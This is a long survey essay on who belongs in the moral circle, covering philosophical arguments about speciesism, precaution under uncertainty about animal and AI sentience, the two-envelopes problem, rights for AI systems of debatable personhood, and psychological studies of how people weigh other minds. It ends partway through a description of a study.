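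Moral individualism can lower a being's status as well as raise it. Tay-Sachs disease destroys the brain in early childhood, and Rachels thought it was a mistake to treat the life of an infant who has it with more respect than the life of an intelligent chimpanzee, though almost everyone disagrees.

Many people would rather judge the infant by the nature of her kind, as Kumar does. McMahan tests this idea with a case where belonging to a kind is bad for someone. Suppose that all humans are born with original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God left the sin out of one woman, who has never heard of Jesus. It would be unjust to send her to hell just because humans are normally sinful. If her kind can't count against her, it is hard to see why an infant's kind should count in the infant's favour. Someone could reply that guilt has to depend on the individual while protection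 doesn't, but they would need to explain why.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in a late lecture, *The Human Prejudice*. He thought people care about humans because they are human themselves, and that "it's a human being" could be a good enough reason to help someone. He didn't think the universe had a point of view, so he didn't claim that humans were more important from that perspective.

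Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study us carefully and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that a human who agreed to help them would have missed something, and that we could fairly ask which side that person was on.

Many people will share this reaction, but it may have more to do with self-defence than with species. People are morally allowed to resist someone who is trying to kill them, even if the attacker means well. This doesn't show that they may harm beings that pose no threat to them, such as hens.

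McMahan makes two objections to the idea that humans owe each other loyalty. First, visitors from Mars would not share this loyalty, so it would give them no reason to treat a severely disabled human better than a dog with a similar mind, except perhaps for the sake of the humans who care about her. Most people think the Martians would have a reason to do so for her own sake. Second, being someone's parent matters morally but belonging to the same race does not, and he thinks, as Jaquet does, that belonging to the same species is merely a biological relation, like belonging to the same race. Williams thought the comparison with race was unfair because racists usually feel they have to give a further reason, such as a false claim that the other race is less intelligent, while people who help someone because she is human don't feel they need one.

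Even if Williams is right, loyalty justifies less than people often claim. A father may feed his daughter before a neighbour's child, but he may not take that child's kidney for her. If loyalty to humans works the same way, it allows people to save a human before a pig, but it doesn't justify confining the pig for cheaper bacon.

### A stronger claim for humans

Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, accepts that the cat's pain is a reason not to pull its tail. She disagrees with Singer about how much an animal's suffering should count. Her argument is roughly this:

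1. Certain capacities entitle those who have them to a privileged place in the moral community.
2. Normal humans have these capacities, and other animals apparently don't.
3. So we may give more weight to human interests than to the comparable interests of animals.

She has three capacities in mind. First, humans can be morally responsible for what they do, but if rats get into a house and bite the children, nobody can persuade them that they are being unfair. Second, humans can help someone simply because they recognise that the person's pain is bad. Third, they want to pursue their own purposes and not be the instrument of someone else's will.

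Steinbock says speciesism isn't like sexism. Men who kept women out of universities said that women couldn't benefit from education, which was false, whereas cows really can't benefit from it. Singer replies that the factual mistake wasn't the main problem with sexism, since he doesn't think equality depends on intelligence.

Steinbock also argues that if a starving dog's suffering counts as much as a starving child's, then a charity that feeds children before dogs is merely looking after its own, like a Catholic charity that feeds Catholics first. We would admire the Catholic charity for feeding all children first come, first served, but we would not admire a charity for treating children and dogs that way. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the charity has no better reason than looking after its own to feed the children first. But a unitarian can agree that the children should eat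 first, because they have much more to lose.

The capacities Steinbock cites seem relevant to some kinds of treatment and not to others. Only a being that wants to run its own life can resent being a slave. But a toddler, like an animal, can't understand that biting is unfair, and nobody concludes that his toothache matters less. Steinbock replies that suffering matters more in humans because it stops them from exercising their special capacities. But unitarians, who give equal suffering equal weight whoever feels it, already count what pain prevents a being from doing.

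She admits she can't find a relevant difference that would justify experimenting on a chimpanzee instead of a human with lower capacities. She suggests that we identify more closely with the human because we might have been born with the same disability but couldn't have been born a monkey. She also allows that her horror at such an experiment may not be a moral emotion. She still thinks we have to consider the interests of all sentient creatures, and that this will mean "some radical changes" in how we treat them.

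### Concern that doesn't start from traits

The American philosopher Cora Diamond rejects the question that Singer and Steinbock both try to answer. She thinks a child learns what humans and animals are partly by sitting at a table where, as she puts it, "We are around the table and they are on it." In her view, we don't first discover that people have some important trait and then conclude that we shouldn't eat them.

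She points out that people don't eat their dead, even when doing so would harm nobody, and that they hold a funeral for a newborn baby but not for a puppy. An interest in avoiding pain can't explain either practice. In her view, we are bound to a severely disabled person by an imaginative sense that the person has a human life to lead, whatever the person can do.

Diamond is a vegetarian, and she thinks animals too can be our fellow creatures, beings that share our mortality and can keep us company. She accepts that animals should be treated better but objects to how philosophers argue for it.

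McMahan asks what it means to have a human life to lead, if the phrase isn't just biological. His dog can't reason, and neither can some humans. Diamond would call such a human's condition a terrible human fate but wouldn't say this of the dog, and McMahan can find only biological differences between the two. He also retells the Greek historian Herodotus's story of King Darius of Persia, who brought together some Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, and some Callatians, who ate theirs. Each group was horrified by the other's custom. Customs about the dead can express respect in very different ways, but they can also be badly wrong about who deserves it. Some societies treated the corpses of people from other tribes no better than those of animals.

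Diamond is probably right that most people learn whom to care about through everyday life, such as family meals. Few parents love their baby because of an argument about sentience. But children in a slave-owning household also learn whom to care about this way. They need some way to discover that they were taught wrongly, and an obvious one is to consider what the enslaved people can feel and want.

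### What history shows

The historical argument starts from mistakes like that one:

1. Past societies confidently gave little or no weight to the interests of many people because of their race, sex or nation.
2. Those societies were wrong.
3. We are just as confident in excluding some beings now.
4. So we may well be wrong too.

The conclusion is modest and hard to deny. But people exclude both pigs and stones from moral concern, and the argument doesn't show which of these exclusions are mistakes.

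Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, doubts that there is a general trend towards including more beings. He argues that people who see one overlook the beings that modern societies have stopped caring about. The gods were at the centre of moral life for ancient Greeks and Romans, and their wishes affected wars and laws. Sacred animals have lost their protection. Infants and fetuses have gained and lost moral status several times. He also discusses prisoners, quoting an estimate that at least 50,000 men are in solitary confinement in the United States on any given day.

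The dead may have lost the most moral consideration. In 1379 William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, largely so that its members would pray for his soul forever, and paid for ten chaplains to do it. Its members now say two prayers a year for him. Europeans also ground up Egyptian mummies to make brown paint.

Some of these examples are better than others. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that people haven't become more humane if they stopped executing witches only because they no longer believe in them. Likewise, an atheist who makes no sacrifices to Apollo hasn't decided that Apollo's interests don't matter. *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a summary of the essay with comments, makes a similar point about factory farming. People in the past might have confined animals just as closely if they had known how.

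Prisoners are a stronger example because nobody doubts that they exist or can suffer. Their case shows that the moral circle can shrink, but not that it usually does.

Anthis and Paez think that societies have wrongly excluded groups far more often than they have wrongly included them. They may be right, but nobody can count the mistakes without first deciding who belongs in the circle, and someone with different moral views, such as a Roman priest, would count different mistakes.

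The historical argument is strongest when a society's exclusions violate its own standards. Slave owners knew that their own pain and the loss of their own children mattered, and slaves could suffer in the same ways. The same reasoning applies to pigs, at least with regard to pain, but not to stones. For plants or robots without feelings, history gives us little more than a reason to be modest. We therefore need the consistency argument to identify which exclusions might be mistaken.

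*Beyond the Expanding Circle* (Ruiz, 2026) distinguishes the moral circle's *width*, which is how many beings count, from its *depth*, which is how much each of them counts. Most societies gave women some moral standing, but too little. "Exclusion" is therefore often the wrong word for how people were treated, and a lot of progress consisted of giving more weight to people who were already inside the circle.

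### Who gains from the boundary

Ouyang's comparison of humans to Chinese emperors suggested that our intuitions about mice are biased. The same suspicion applies to the whole boundary of the moral circle:

1. Humans decide which beings count, and they benefit from excluding animals.
2. People tend to believe what benefits them, whether or not it is true.
3. The excluded animals can't argue back.
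4. So humans should be less confident that they have drawn the boundary in the right place.

In a passage that Steinbock quotes, Singer says humans can easily award themselves a special dignity, because other humans won't refuse the compliment and "those to whom we deny the honour are unable to object."

An argument like this is called a *debunking* argument because it is meant to weaken a belief by explaining why people hold it. Like the charge of bias against Kagan, it doesn't show that the belief is false.

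It also works less well against beliefs that go against our inclinations. Steinbock says she might love her dog much more than a child she has never met and still feel obliged to feed the child first, so she isn't making an excuse for doing what she wants. But she admits that such feelings can also mislead us. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he thinks he is stealing from Jim's owner.

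The argument is stronger when someone believes whatever is convenient in each case. Many people in the West keep dogs as pets and are disgusted by the idea of eating them, but eat fish with little thought for their welfare. Fish may well feel less than dogs do, but few people who eat fish have looked into whether this is true.

### The far future

Anthis and Paez also argue that widening the circle now could do an enormous amount of good later. A simplified version of their argument is:

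1. Most of the sentient beings who will ever live may live in the far future.
2. Many of them may be unlike us, and people may not care much about them.
3. If people widen their moral circle now, their successors will be more likely to care about such beings.
4. So widening the circle should be a priority for anyone who wants to do the most good.

Some advocates of widening the moral circle are concerned about future beings such as sentient computer programs, which people could use for work or entertainment much as farms use animals now. If humanity settled other planets, there could be far more of these programs than there are animals today. *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, a blog post, distinguishes the risk that few beings will exist in the future from the risk that many will exist and have terrible lives. Widening the circle is meant to reduce the second risk.

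This is an argument about priorities, so it won't persuade someone who thinks these beings don't matter. It also depends heavily on the third premise. Anthis and Paez point out that William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. They cite psychological research which found that people who see a sharp divide between humans and animals tend to be more prejudiced against other groups of humans.

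This evidence suggests that different kinds of concern go together, but not that one causes the other. Wilberforce may have cared about both slaves and animals because he was a compassionate man. And even if concern for slaves led some people to care about animals, it took a long time and didn't prevent factory farming. Anthis and Paez also mention an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people's values to change as they reflect. If future people would come to care about sentient programs anyway, persuading people to care about hens now would make less difference to those programs.

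The premise is more plausible for decisions that are hard to reverse. Anthis and Paez suggest that if an animal became a legal person, a sentient program could more easily become one later.

### Would a wider circle dilute concern?

Someone who accepts all these arguments may still worry that people's concern is limited. Suppose a community has 1,000 doses of a medicine for the 1,000 beings it cares about. If it admits 9,000 more and divides the medicine equally, everyone gets a tenth of a dose. If the newcomers don't actually matter, the community has taken 900 doses from those who do.

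Anthis and Paez argue that we should weigh a policy by how likely it is to be right on each moral view we take seriously, and that wrongly excluding beings has been a more common mistake than wrongly including them. This is reasonable, but it means we should sometimes leave beings out of the moral circle, when they are unlikely to matter morally and including them would require large sacrifices from those already in it.

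Very small animals could together count for more than humanity, even if each counted for very little. Anthis and Paez cite an estimate of over a quintillion tiny wild animals such as insects, or at least 125 million for each of the world's about 8 billion humans. If each one counted for a millionth as much as a person, together they would count for at least 125 times as much as humanity. Many people would take this as a reason to leave insects out of the moral circle, though Sebo argues that even a small chance that a being is sentient can be enough to include it.

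Widening the moral circle need not reduce concern for those already in it, because much of what we owe others is simply not to mistreat them. A man who stops kicking his dog doesn't love his children less. Refraining from cruelty takes nothing away from those who already count, unless they were benefiting from it. A ban on cages would make eggs more expensive, but that wouldn't mean caring less about the people who buy them. The worry that those already in the circle will get less is most serious for aid, where money spent on one being can't be spent on another.

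People's sympathy may be limited even if their moral duties aren't. *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) suggests that institutions could work around people's psychological limits, so that nobody has to extend their concern any further. A shopper doesn't need to feel anything for hens if the law requires every farm to give them more space.

### Counting without being treated differently

A being can belong to the moral circle without being a person. In Ruiz's terms, the circle can become very wide while staying shallow at the edges, meaning that it can include many kinds of beings but give those at the edges less moral weight.

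The moral circle can also widen in what people say without changing much in what they do. Anthis and Paez distinguish a *self-reported* circle from a *choice-based* one, which is who matters judging by people's choices. In one survey, about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals have roughly the same ability to feel pain and discomfort as humans. Someone could believe this without believing that the pain matters, but few people would say it is fine to torture a pig for fun. Yet about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian stayed at around 5% or 6% from 1999 to 2018.

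These people may still give the animals' pain some weight, perhaps enough to support a ban on the worst cages, but not enough to change what they buy. Most people already agree that pigs can suffer. A campaigner against pig crates still has to persuade them that this suffering matters more than the higher price of crate-free bacon, but doesn't have to convince them that a pig is a person.

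## Acting when it is uncertain whether a mind matters

Hardly anyone doubts that pigs can suffer. People often don't know whether crabs, insects or AI systems can, but they still have to decide how to treat them.

Sebo imagines that you share an apartment with two roommates who look and act human, and then you learn that one is a Neanderthal and the other is a robot with silicon chips for a brain. You would probably still believe that the Neanderthal has feelings, but you might start to wonder about the robot. WellBeing International describes this example on its page about Sebo's 2025 book *The Moral Circle*.

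You would then be uncertain about the factual question of whether the robot feels anything, and you might also be uncertain about the moral question of whether it must feel anything to matter. A sentientist says it must, while Mogensen thinks others could wrong an agent like Artemis even if she has no feelings.

To see how the two uncertainties combine, suppose you are sure that the robot has goals of its own, and you think there is a 10% chance that having goals is enough to matter. If it isn't enough, the robot matters only if it is sentient, which you think is 5% likely. The chance that it matters is then

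0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

or 14.5%, nearly three times the chance that it can feel. Sebo (2024), in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, defends allowing for both kinds of uncertainty, and notes that the philosopher Jonathan Birch has expressed doubts about doing so.

### A one-in-a-thousand chance

*The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo, 2018) compares three principles for treating a being that might be sentient. An *incautionary* principle allows us to treat it as if it isn't. A *precautionary* principle requires us to treat it as if it is. An *expected value* principle requires us to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Sebo found the incautionary principle the least plausible.

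In *The Moral Circle* he proposes a rule that supporters of both other principles could accept. If there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a being matters, we should give it some consideration in decisions that affect it. People already take risks of this size seriously when a lot is at stake. A demolition crew that thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone was inside a building would check before knocking it down.

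Sebo thinks all vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems meet this standard. Sebo's earlier chapter, *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022), put the number of beings that deserve at least some consideration in the quintillions.

"Some consideration" can be as little as doing more research, though. The rule also leaves open whether a being that probably matters should get more consideration than one that probably doesn't, and whether a one-in-a-million chance should count at all. So it includes insects in the moral circle but doesn't specify what anyone should give up for them.

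### Proportionate precautions

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) begins with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26. She was unresponsive for about five months, and her doctors presumed she was unconscious. After she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she described trying to hold her breath to escape the pain when staff put a suction tube in her mouth. Nobody had told her about her feeding tube, and she had wondered why she didn't eat.

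Birch wants to prevent such mistakes without first settling which beings are sentient. He calls a being a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient, and if that evidence is detailed enough to help people design precautions. Adult insects and most crabs qualify. Spiders and insect larvae don't yet, but he thinks scientists should study them urgently. Anyone whose decision might make a sentience candidate suffer is reckless or negligent if they don't consider which precautions would be *proportionate*, meaning enough to address the risk without going too far.

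He suggests four tests of proportionality. Consider a rule that cooks must stun crabs before boiling them:

- The rule must be permissible in principle. It can't violate basic human rights, for example.
- It must be adequate. It should reduce the risk of suffering to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible option can.
- It must be reasonably necessary. If stunning is enough, a ban on eating crab would go too far.
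- It must be consistent with how society handles similar risks, such as those in slaughtering other animals, or there must be a good reason for the difference.

Scientists would advise on the facts, but a panel of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens would apply the tests and make a recommendation to elected representatives.

The panel would not have to multiply the probability that crabs feel pain by the amount they would feel. Birch says there are no agreed, precise probabilities to multiply and no agreed way to compare the welfare of different species. He asks, for example, whether a year of well-being for a dog should count as much as a year for a human, or seven times as much. Any formula would depend on answers to such questions, and he thinks that in a democracy experts alone shouldn't decide them.

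In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2026), Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that Birch's framework depends almost entirely on what counts as proportionate, and that he leaves this to committees of humans. No such committee would consider razing London to save the insects and other animals that die there every year, but Birch's principles don't explain why not.

They also point out that the advice to be cautious doesn't specify which mistake to avoid. Suppose a runaway trolley will either kill your neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants. It could seem cautious to save the neighbour, who can certainly suffer, or to save the ants in case they can suffer too.

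Birch's approach works well for the crabs, because stunning them is only a small burden on people. It gives a panel member much less help when a large human interest conflicts with the interests of a great many animals. She might be tempted to do the multiplication after all.

### When small probabilities outweigh people

The expected benefit of helping a group of animals is the number of animals, times the probability that they are sentient, times how much each would gain if it were. Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, gives an example that compares helping shrimp with helping people at a similar cost:

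| | Number | Chance of sentience | Gain for each, if sentient | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 100,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| People | 1,000 | 1 | 40 | 40,000 |

Each person would gain 4,000 times as much as a sentient shrimp would, and the shrimp probably aren't sentient. But there are 100,000 shrimp for every person, so helping the shrimp has the higher expected value.

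The result is more extreme for insects, which could together outweigh humanity even if each counted for only a millionth as much as a person. A low chance of sentience needn't change that. With Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's estimate of 10¹⁹ insects and a 10% chance that they are sentient, their total expected weight is

10¹⁹ × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 10¹²

or a trillion people, which is about 125 times the number of people alive. If this is right, humans make up less than 1% of what matters.

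Sebo calls a related result the *rebugnant conclusion*, a pun on the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". The result is that if a population of ants would have more total pleasure than a population of humans, we should choose the ants over the humans, other things being equal. He calls the version for microbes "Pascal's bugging". Microbes are much less likely to be sentient than ants, but there are so many of them that they might outweigh everyone else.

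### Replies to the calculation

One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. A cut-off of 0.1% would exclude microbes if their chance of sentience is lower than that, but it would still include insects at 10%. Raising it above 10% would be hard to justify, since nobody would demolish a building that had a 5% chance of containing a child. Any cut-off also makes a tiny difference in probability decisive. With a cut-off of 0.1%, a vast number of animals could outweigh a city if their chance of sentience were 0.11%, but would count for nothing if it were 0.09%.

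Others reject the rule of always maximising expected value. Critics call it *fanatical* because, when the prize is large enough, it favours a bet that will almost certainly fail. Clatterbuck imagines a philanthropist, Jane, who moves millions of dollars from feeding malnourished children to improving insect farms, though she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects are sentient. Jane has almost certainly achieved nothing, so someone who strongly dislikes wasting effort would feed the children instead.

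But Clatterbuck shows that another kind of caution, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, has the opposite effect. In the shrimp example, the worst outcome is that the shrimp are sentient and nobody helps them, so the formula she uses raises the advantage of helping them from 60,000 units to 150,000. Anyone who dislikes acting on probabilities that are mostly guesswork has a reason to help the people instead, or to pay for research on shrimp.

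In disliking wasted effort, Jane may also be too concerned with whether she herself makes a difference. Suppose 1,000 donors each help a different kind of animal, and each kind has an independent 1% chance of being sentient. Each donor will probably achieve nothing, but together they will almost certainly help some sentient animals. It would be strange if every donor had good reason not to help. The example is less relevant to real animals, whose chances of sentience aren't independent, since evidence about crabs is also some evidence about shrimp.

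A hierarchical view can change the result too. If a person's welfare counts ten times as much as a shrimp's, the people's expected gain becomes 400,000 and helping them is better. Clatterbuck thinks such weights are arbitrary, because people can choose whatever number gives the answer they already believed. Kagan argues for a hierarchy, but his argument doesn't establish how large the difference should be. The result for insects would reverse only if a person's welfare counted more than about 125 times as much as an equal amount of an insect's.

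Sebo accepts the rebugnant conclusion in principle but thinks it matters less in practice. Many insects die soon after hatching, so their lives may contain more suffering than pleasure, and creating more of them might not be good. Humans also have to look after themselves to be able to help other beings later. He thinks it is acceptable to put humanity first to some extent for now, but that we should become able to do more for other species. He also thinks we may one day have to live mainly for their benefit.

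Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find his advice for the present too mild for his premises. They say that if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, asking people to put themselves first a little less is like asking a slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. One of them is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, but the other would rather give up or qualify any principle that implies this.

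Rejecting the conclusion is reasonable, but it means giving up the calculation's assumption that small amounts of welfare in different individuals add up without limit. Anyone who denies this assumption can put people first without claiming to know that insects feel nothing. They would still have to explain when welfare does add up, since most people think saving five strangers is better than saving one.

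### The two-envelopes problem

These calculations use the probability that an animal is sentient, and whether it is sentient is a matter of fact. Averaging over different *moral* views about how much an animal counts is much harder. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* illustrates this with a choice between sparing one person and sparing two elephants from temporary pain.

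Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that each elephant counts as much as the person, and a 50% chance that each counts for only a quarter as much because moral weight depends on brain size. (The quarter comes from an outdated count of elephants' neurons, but the example works with any similar figure.) You could fix the person's value at 1 and work out the elephants' value, or fix the value of the two elephants together at 1 and work out the person's:

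| | Two elephants, if the person is 1 | The person, if two elephants are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each elephant counts equally | 2 | 0.5 |
| Each elephant counts for a quarter | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The same beliefs can lead to opposite choices depending on the unit of value. If the unit is the person, the elephants are worth 1.25 and should be spared, but if the unit is the elephants, the person is worth 1.25 and should be spared instead.

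The problem takes its name from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one and reason that the other has either half or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times what you have. So you should switch, but by the same reasoning you should then switch back.

When the uncertainty is purely factual, there is a solution. Suppose all that matters is how much activity there is in the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. We have measured this in humans and call one human's activity 1 unit. We haven't measured it in elephants, but we think two of them together have either 0.5 or 2 units, with equal probability. The average is 1.25, so making the two elephants happy is a better bet than making one human happy. Fixing the elephants' value at 1 instead would be a mistake, because the unit would then be four times as large in the second case as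 in the first.

Two moral theories have no shared unit like this. If we multiply all the values in the brain-size theory by 1,000, its recommendations don't change, but the average becomes 500.5 for the person and 251 for the elephants, so the person now wins. Neither theory gives a basis for deciding whether to multiply by 1,000.

*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* argues that the problem doesn't affect Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, because these don't average over different moral theories. The shrimp calculation also avoids it, provided we assume that equal welfare counts equally. The problem does arise when someone is unsure whether to believe Singer or Kagan and tries to average their answers.

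One possible solution is to score outcomes under each theory on the same scale, from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best. In the elephant case, both options then score 0.5. But Reducing Suffering points out that this method would probably favour selfishness for someone who is unsure whether only their own welfare matters, because it is much easier to bring one person close to their best possible life than to do the same for every animal on Earth.

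Reducing Suffering favors bargaining. Each moral view you find plausible gets a faction in an imagined parliament, and the factions divide your resources or make deals. A donor who is evenly split between Singer and Kagan might give half of her money to shrimp and half to people. Neither side can take everything just because its numbers are larger. It is less clear what the factions should do with something they can't divide, such as a single dose of painkiller, though they could take turns over a series of such choices.

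### Beings that may be persons

We may be sure that a being deserves some consideration but unsure whether it is a person. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, says an AI system has *debatable personhood* if, for all we know, it may be a person or may fall far short of being one. Treating such a system as a person may sacrifice real human interests for nothing if it isn't one, while not doing so may do it a terrible wrong if it is.

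In the essay *Debatable AI Persons*, he considers a group of AI systems that have a 15% chance of being conscious persons and an 85% chance of being ordinary objects. He compares five ways of treating them:

- *No rights.* Owners could use, alter or delete the systems as they liked. This costs humans nothing, but if the systems are persons, it amounts to slavery and murder.
- *Full rights.* A rescuer would have to save two of the systems before one human, though they are probably just objects. The systems could vote, own property and reproduce, so large numbers of them could decide elections. People also couldn't monitor them closely or shut them down, even if they developed goals that threatened humanity.
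- *Animal-like rights.* Nobody could abuse the systems for fun or delete them without a good reason. But human interests would win any serious conflict, so if the systems are persons, this is still slavery.
- *Rights weighted by probability.* Each system would count for 15% of a person. A rescuer would save seven of them before one human, since 7 × 0.15 is 1.05, but would save the human before six.
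- *Patchy rights.* The systems would have some rights in full and others not at all. They might have free speech and protection from assault, robbery and murder, but no right to reproduce or to be rescued.

A compromise that weights the systems' rights by the probability that they are persons would still oppress them if they are, and a large enough number of them could still outvote humans. It also doesn't work for many rights. If that probability were 15%, for example, a thief who took $100 from one of them would have to return only $15.

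It also treats a right as if it were an amount of welfare. Suppose a hunter sees something move behind a bush and thinks there is a 15% chance that it is a person. He may not shoot for sport, and nobody would say that the possible victim has only 15% of a right to life. But if a firefighter can save either a child or two bundles that each have a 15% chance of being a child, she should save the child. A small chance of personhood therefore seems to give a being strong protection against unnecessary killing, but a much weaker claim to be rescued.

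This supports patchy rights, which Schwitzgebel thinks might be the best of the five. A society could grant a right when withholding it would seriously harm a person and granting it would burden humans little. Protection from assault meets this test much better than the vote does. Property is a harder case, because persons who could own nothing would depend completely on others, while systems that could own anything might become enormously powerful. He suggests capping their income and wealth at a comfortable middle-class level.

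Even so, if the systems are persons, giving them only some rights would make them second-class citizens, and if they aren't, humans would still make serious sacrifices and take serious risks. Schwitzgebel therefore prefers that we not create such systems unless it is truly necessary. This advice doesn't help with dolphins and great apes, which may also be persons but already exist.

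## How people in fact weigh the suffering of other minds

Birch would let a panel of randomly chosen citizens recommend how to treat crabs. Psychologists have studied how ordinary people compare minds, mostly by giving Americans online surveys and imaginary dilemmas.

### Feeling and acting

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had visitors to a website compare 13 characters, two at a time, including a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dog, a frog, a robot and God. Each survey asked either about one of 18 mental capacities, such as whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was better able to feel pain, or for a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. They collected 2,399 completed surveys.

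"Dimensions of Mind Perception" (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found that people judge minds on two dimensions: *experience*, which includes capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and *agency*, which includes capacities such as self-control, planning and thought. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience.

Experience and agency correlated with different moral judgments. The more experience a character seemed to have, the more it would pain people to harm it (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation with agency was much weaker (0.26). The more agency a character seemed to have, the more people thought it deserved punishment if it had caused a death (0.82, against 0.22 for experience).

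This might suggest that people don't think a person's suffering counts for more, since persons differ from other sentient beings mainly in agency. But the question was which character would be more painful *for you* to harm, and someone could find it harder to hurt a baby than a man without thinking the baby's pain matters more. Both dimensions also correlated with wanting to save a character from destruction and wanting to make it happy.

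Two dimensions may be too few. Weisman and colleagues (2017, quoted in Bownds 2017) reported four studies in which people sorted mental capacities into three groups, relating to the body, the heart and the mind. Gray and colleagues count both hunger and pride as experience, but this account puts them in different groups.

### How far concern extends

*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale that measures both the width and the depth of someone's moral circle. People place 30 entities, from relatives to plants, in one of four zones. An entity in the inner circle scores 3 and one outside the moral boundary scores 0, so the total can range from 0 to 90. In the first study, 117 Americans averaged about 44.

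On one scale of moral concern, people placed family and friends first, then other groups of people, then the more sentient animals. Villains came last, below plants. Nobody doubts that villains are people who can suffer, so the scale reflects what people think a being deserves as well as how much of a mind they think it has.

High scorers were more willing to make sacrifices. In one study, researchers asked 289 people to imagine a dictator who was about to wipe out a group, such as the people of their home town, chimpanzees or redwood trees, and to say how many would have to be at risk before they would die in the group's place. The scale predicted the answers even after the researchers allowed for 17 other measures, including empathy, though the effect was small. In another study, of 91 people, the amount of fear and pain that someone attributed to the 30 entities hardly predicted self-sacrifice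 (a correlation of 0.06, against 0.27 for the scale). A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect, but people can evidently believe that many things suffer without being willing to give something up for them.

Choices about imaginary deaths have no real consequences, so the researchers also tested behaviour. They invited Australian students to write in support of legal personhood for a chimpanzee called Tommy, in a campaign by the organisation that later went to court for Happy the elephant. Among the 89 students in the analysis, each extra point on the scale went with about 6% higher odds of joining. This link is partly to be expected, because the scale's instructions define the inner circle partly as the beings whose treatment you feel personally responsible for.

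### Killing ten to save a hundred

*Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) tested whether most people hold the view that Nozick described, in ten studies with 4,662 participants. In the main dilemma, a virus will kill 100 individuals unless scientists find a vaccine, and they can find it only by infecting ten healthy members of the same species, who will die. In one study, 905 Americans each read a version about one species and rated killing the ten from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). They also said how many individuals the vaccine would have to save to make it right, or that no number would be enough.

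| Species | Average rating | No number is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% |

Greater moral weight can't explain why the humans got more protection, because it would apply to the 100 humans as well as to the ten. The difference seems to be one of rights. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* describes a further study, with 124 participants, that measured people's aversion to harming the few separately from their wish to help the many. The aversion was 1.15 standard deviations weaker for animals than for humans, while the wish to help didn't differ significantly.

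Nozick's formula would allow sacrificing the ten pigs without hesitation, so people who accept it should give ratings near 7. Caviola and colleagues conclude that most people think animals also have rights against harm, but weaker ones than humans have. Woollard and McMahan hold a similar view.

The evidence for these weaker rights is less clear than the evidence that humans have stronger ones. In another of the studies, 557 people judged similar dilemmas about humans, animals or objects. On average, they rated destroying ten paintings or chairs to save 100 at 5.83, compared with 4.70 for animals and 3.28 for humans. Hardly anyone thinks chairs have rights, yet even objects scored below the maximum of 7, so part of the gap between 4.70 and 7 may just reflect a dislike of destroying things or of choosing the end of a scale. Another result fits fairly well with Kagan's prediction that most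 people would kill one rabbit to save five. When the researchers asked 142 people whether killing ten pigs to save 100 was right or wrong, 80% said it was right.

The same 142 people also judged dilemmas that crossed species:

| | To save 100 humans | To save 100 pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Killing ten humans is right | 51.4% | 4.2% |
| Killing ten pigs is right | 85.9% | 80.3% |

The victims in the top row are always human, so their rights should be the same in both columns. Support falls from about half to almost nothing because the beneficiaries are pigs. People therefore seem to give humans more weight as well as stronger rights, although part of the extra weight may come from the belief that a human loses more by dying.

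Most of these dilemmas are about death. In one study about pain, researchers told 200 students on the University of Oxford campus that a laboratory planned painful experiments on 50 infants, or on 50 young pigs, to develop a medicine for thousands of others of the same kind. The experiments would do no lasting harm. Participants could give part of their £3 payment to a group opposing the research, and gave an average of 52p for the infants and 21p for the pigs. So people also protect humans more strongly when only pain is at stake.

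*Sidetracked by trolleys* argues more generally that such dilemmas reveal very little about utilitarian thinking, because utilitarianism is a radical and demanding theory and ordinary people who weigh up lives are not applying it. Someone can think it right to kill ten pigs to save 100 without caring impartially about everyone's welfare. This is a good reason not to call these people utilitarians, but it doesn't affect the comparison between humans and pigs.

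### The clever chimpanzee

People might favour humans because humans have richer minds, or just because they are human. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate these explanations in six studies with 2,217 participants.

In the first study, 250 people read about humans and chimpanzees at two mental levels. Those at the higher level had some language, some self-awareness and a basic sense of right and wrong, and could make simple plans. Those at the lower level had no self-awareness and acted mostly on impulse. All could suffer equally. Two individuals had a fatal disease, but there was only enough medicine for one.

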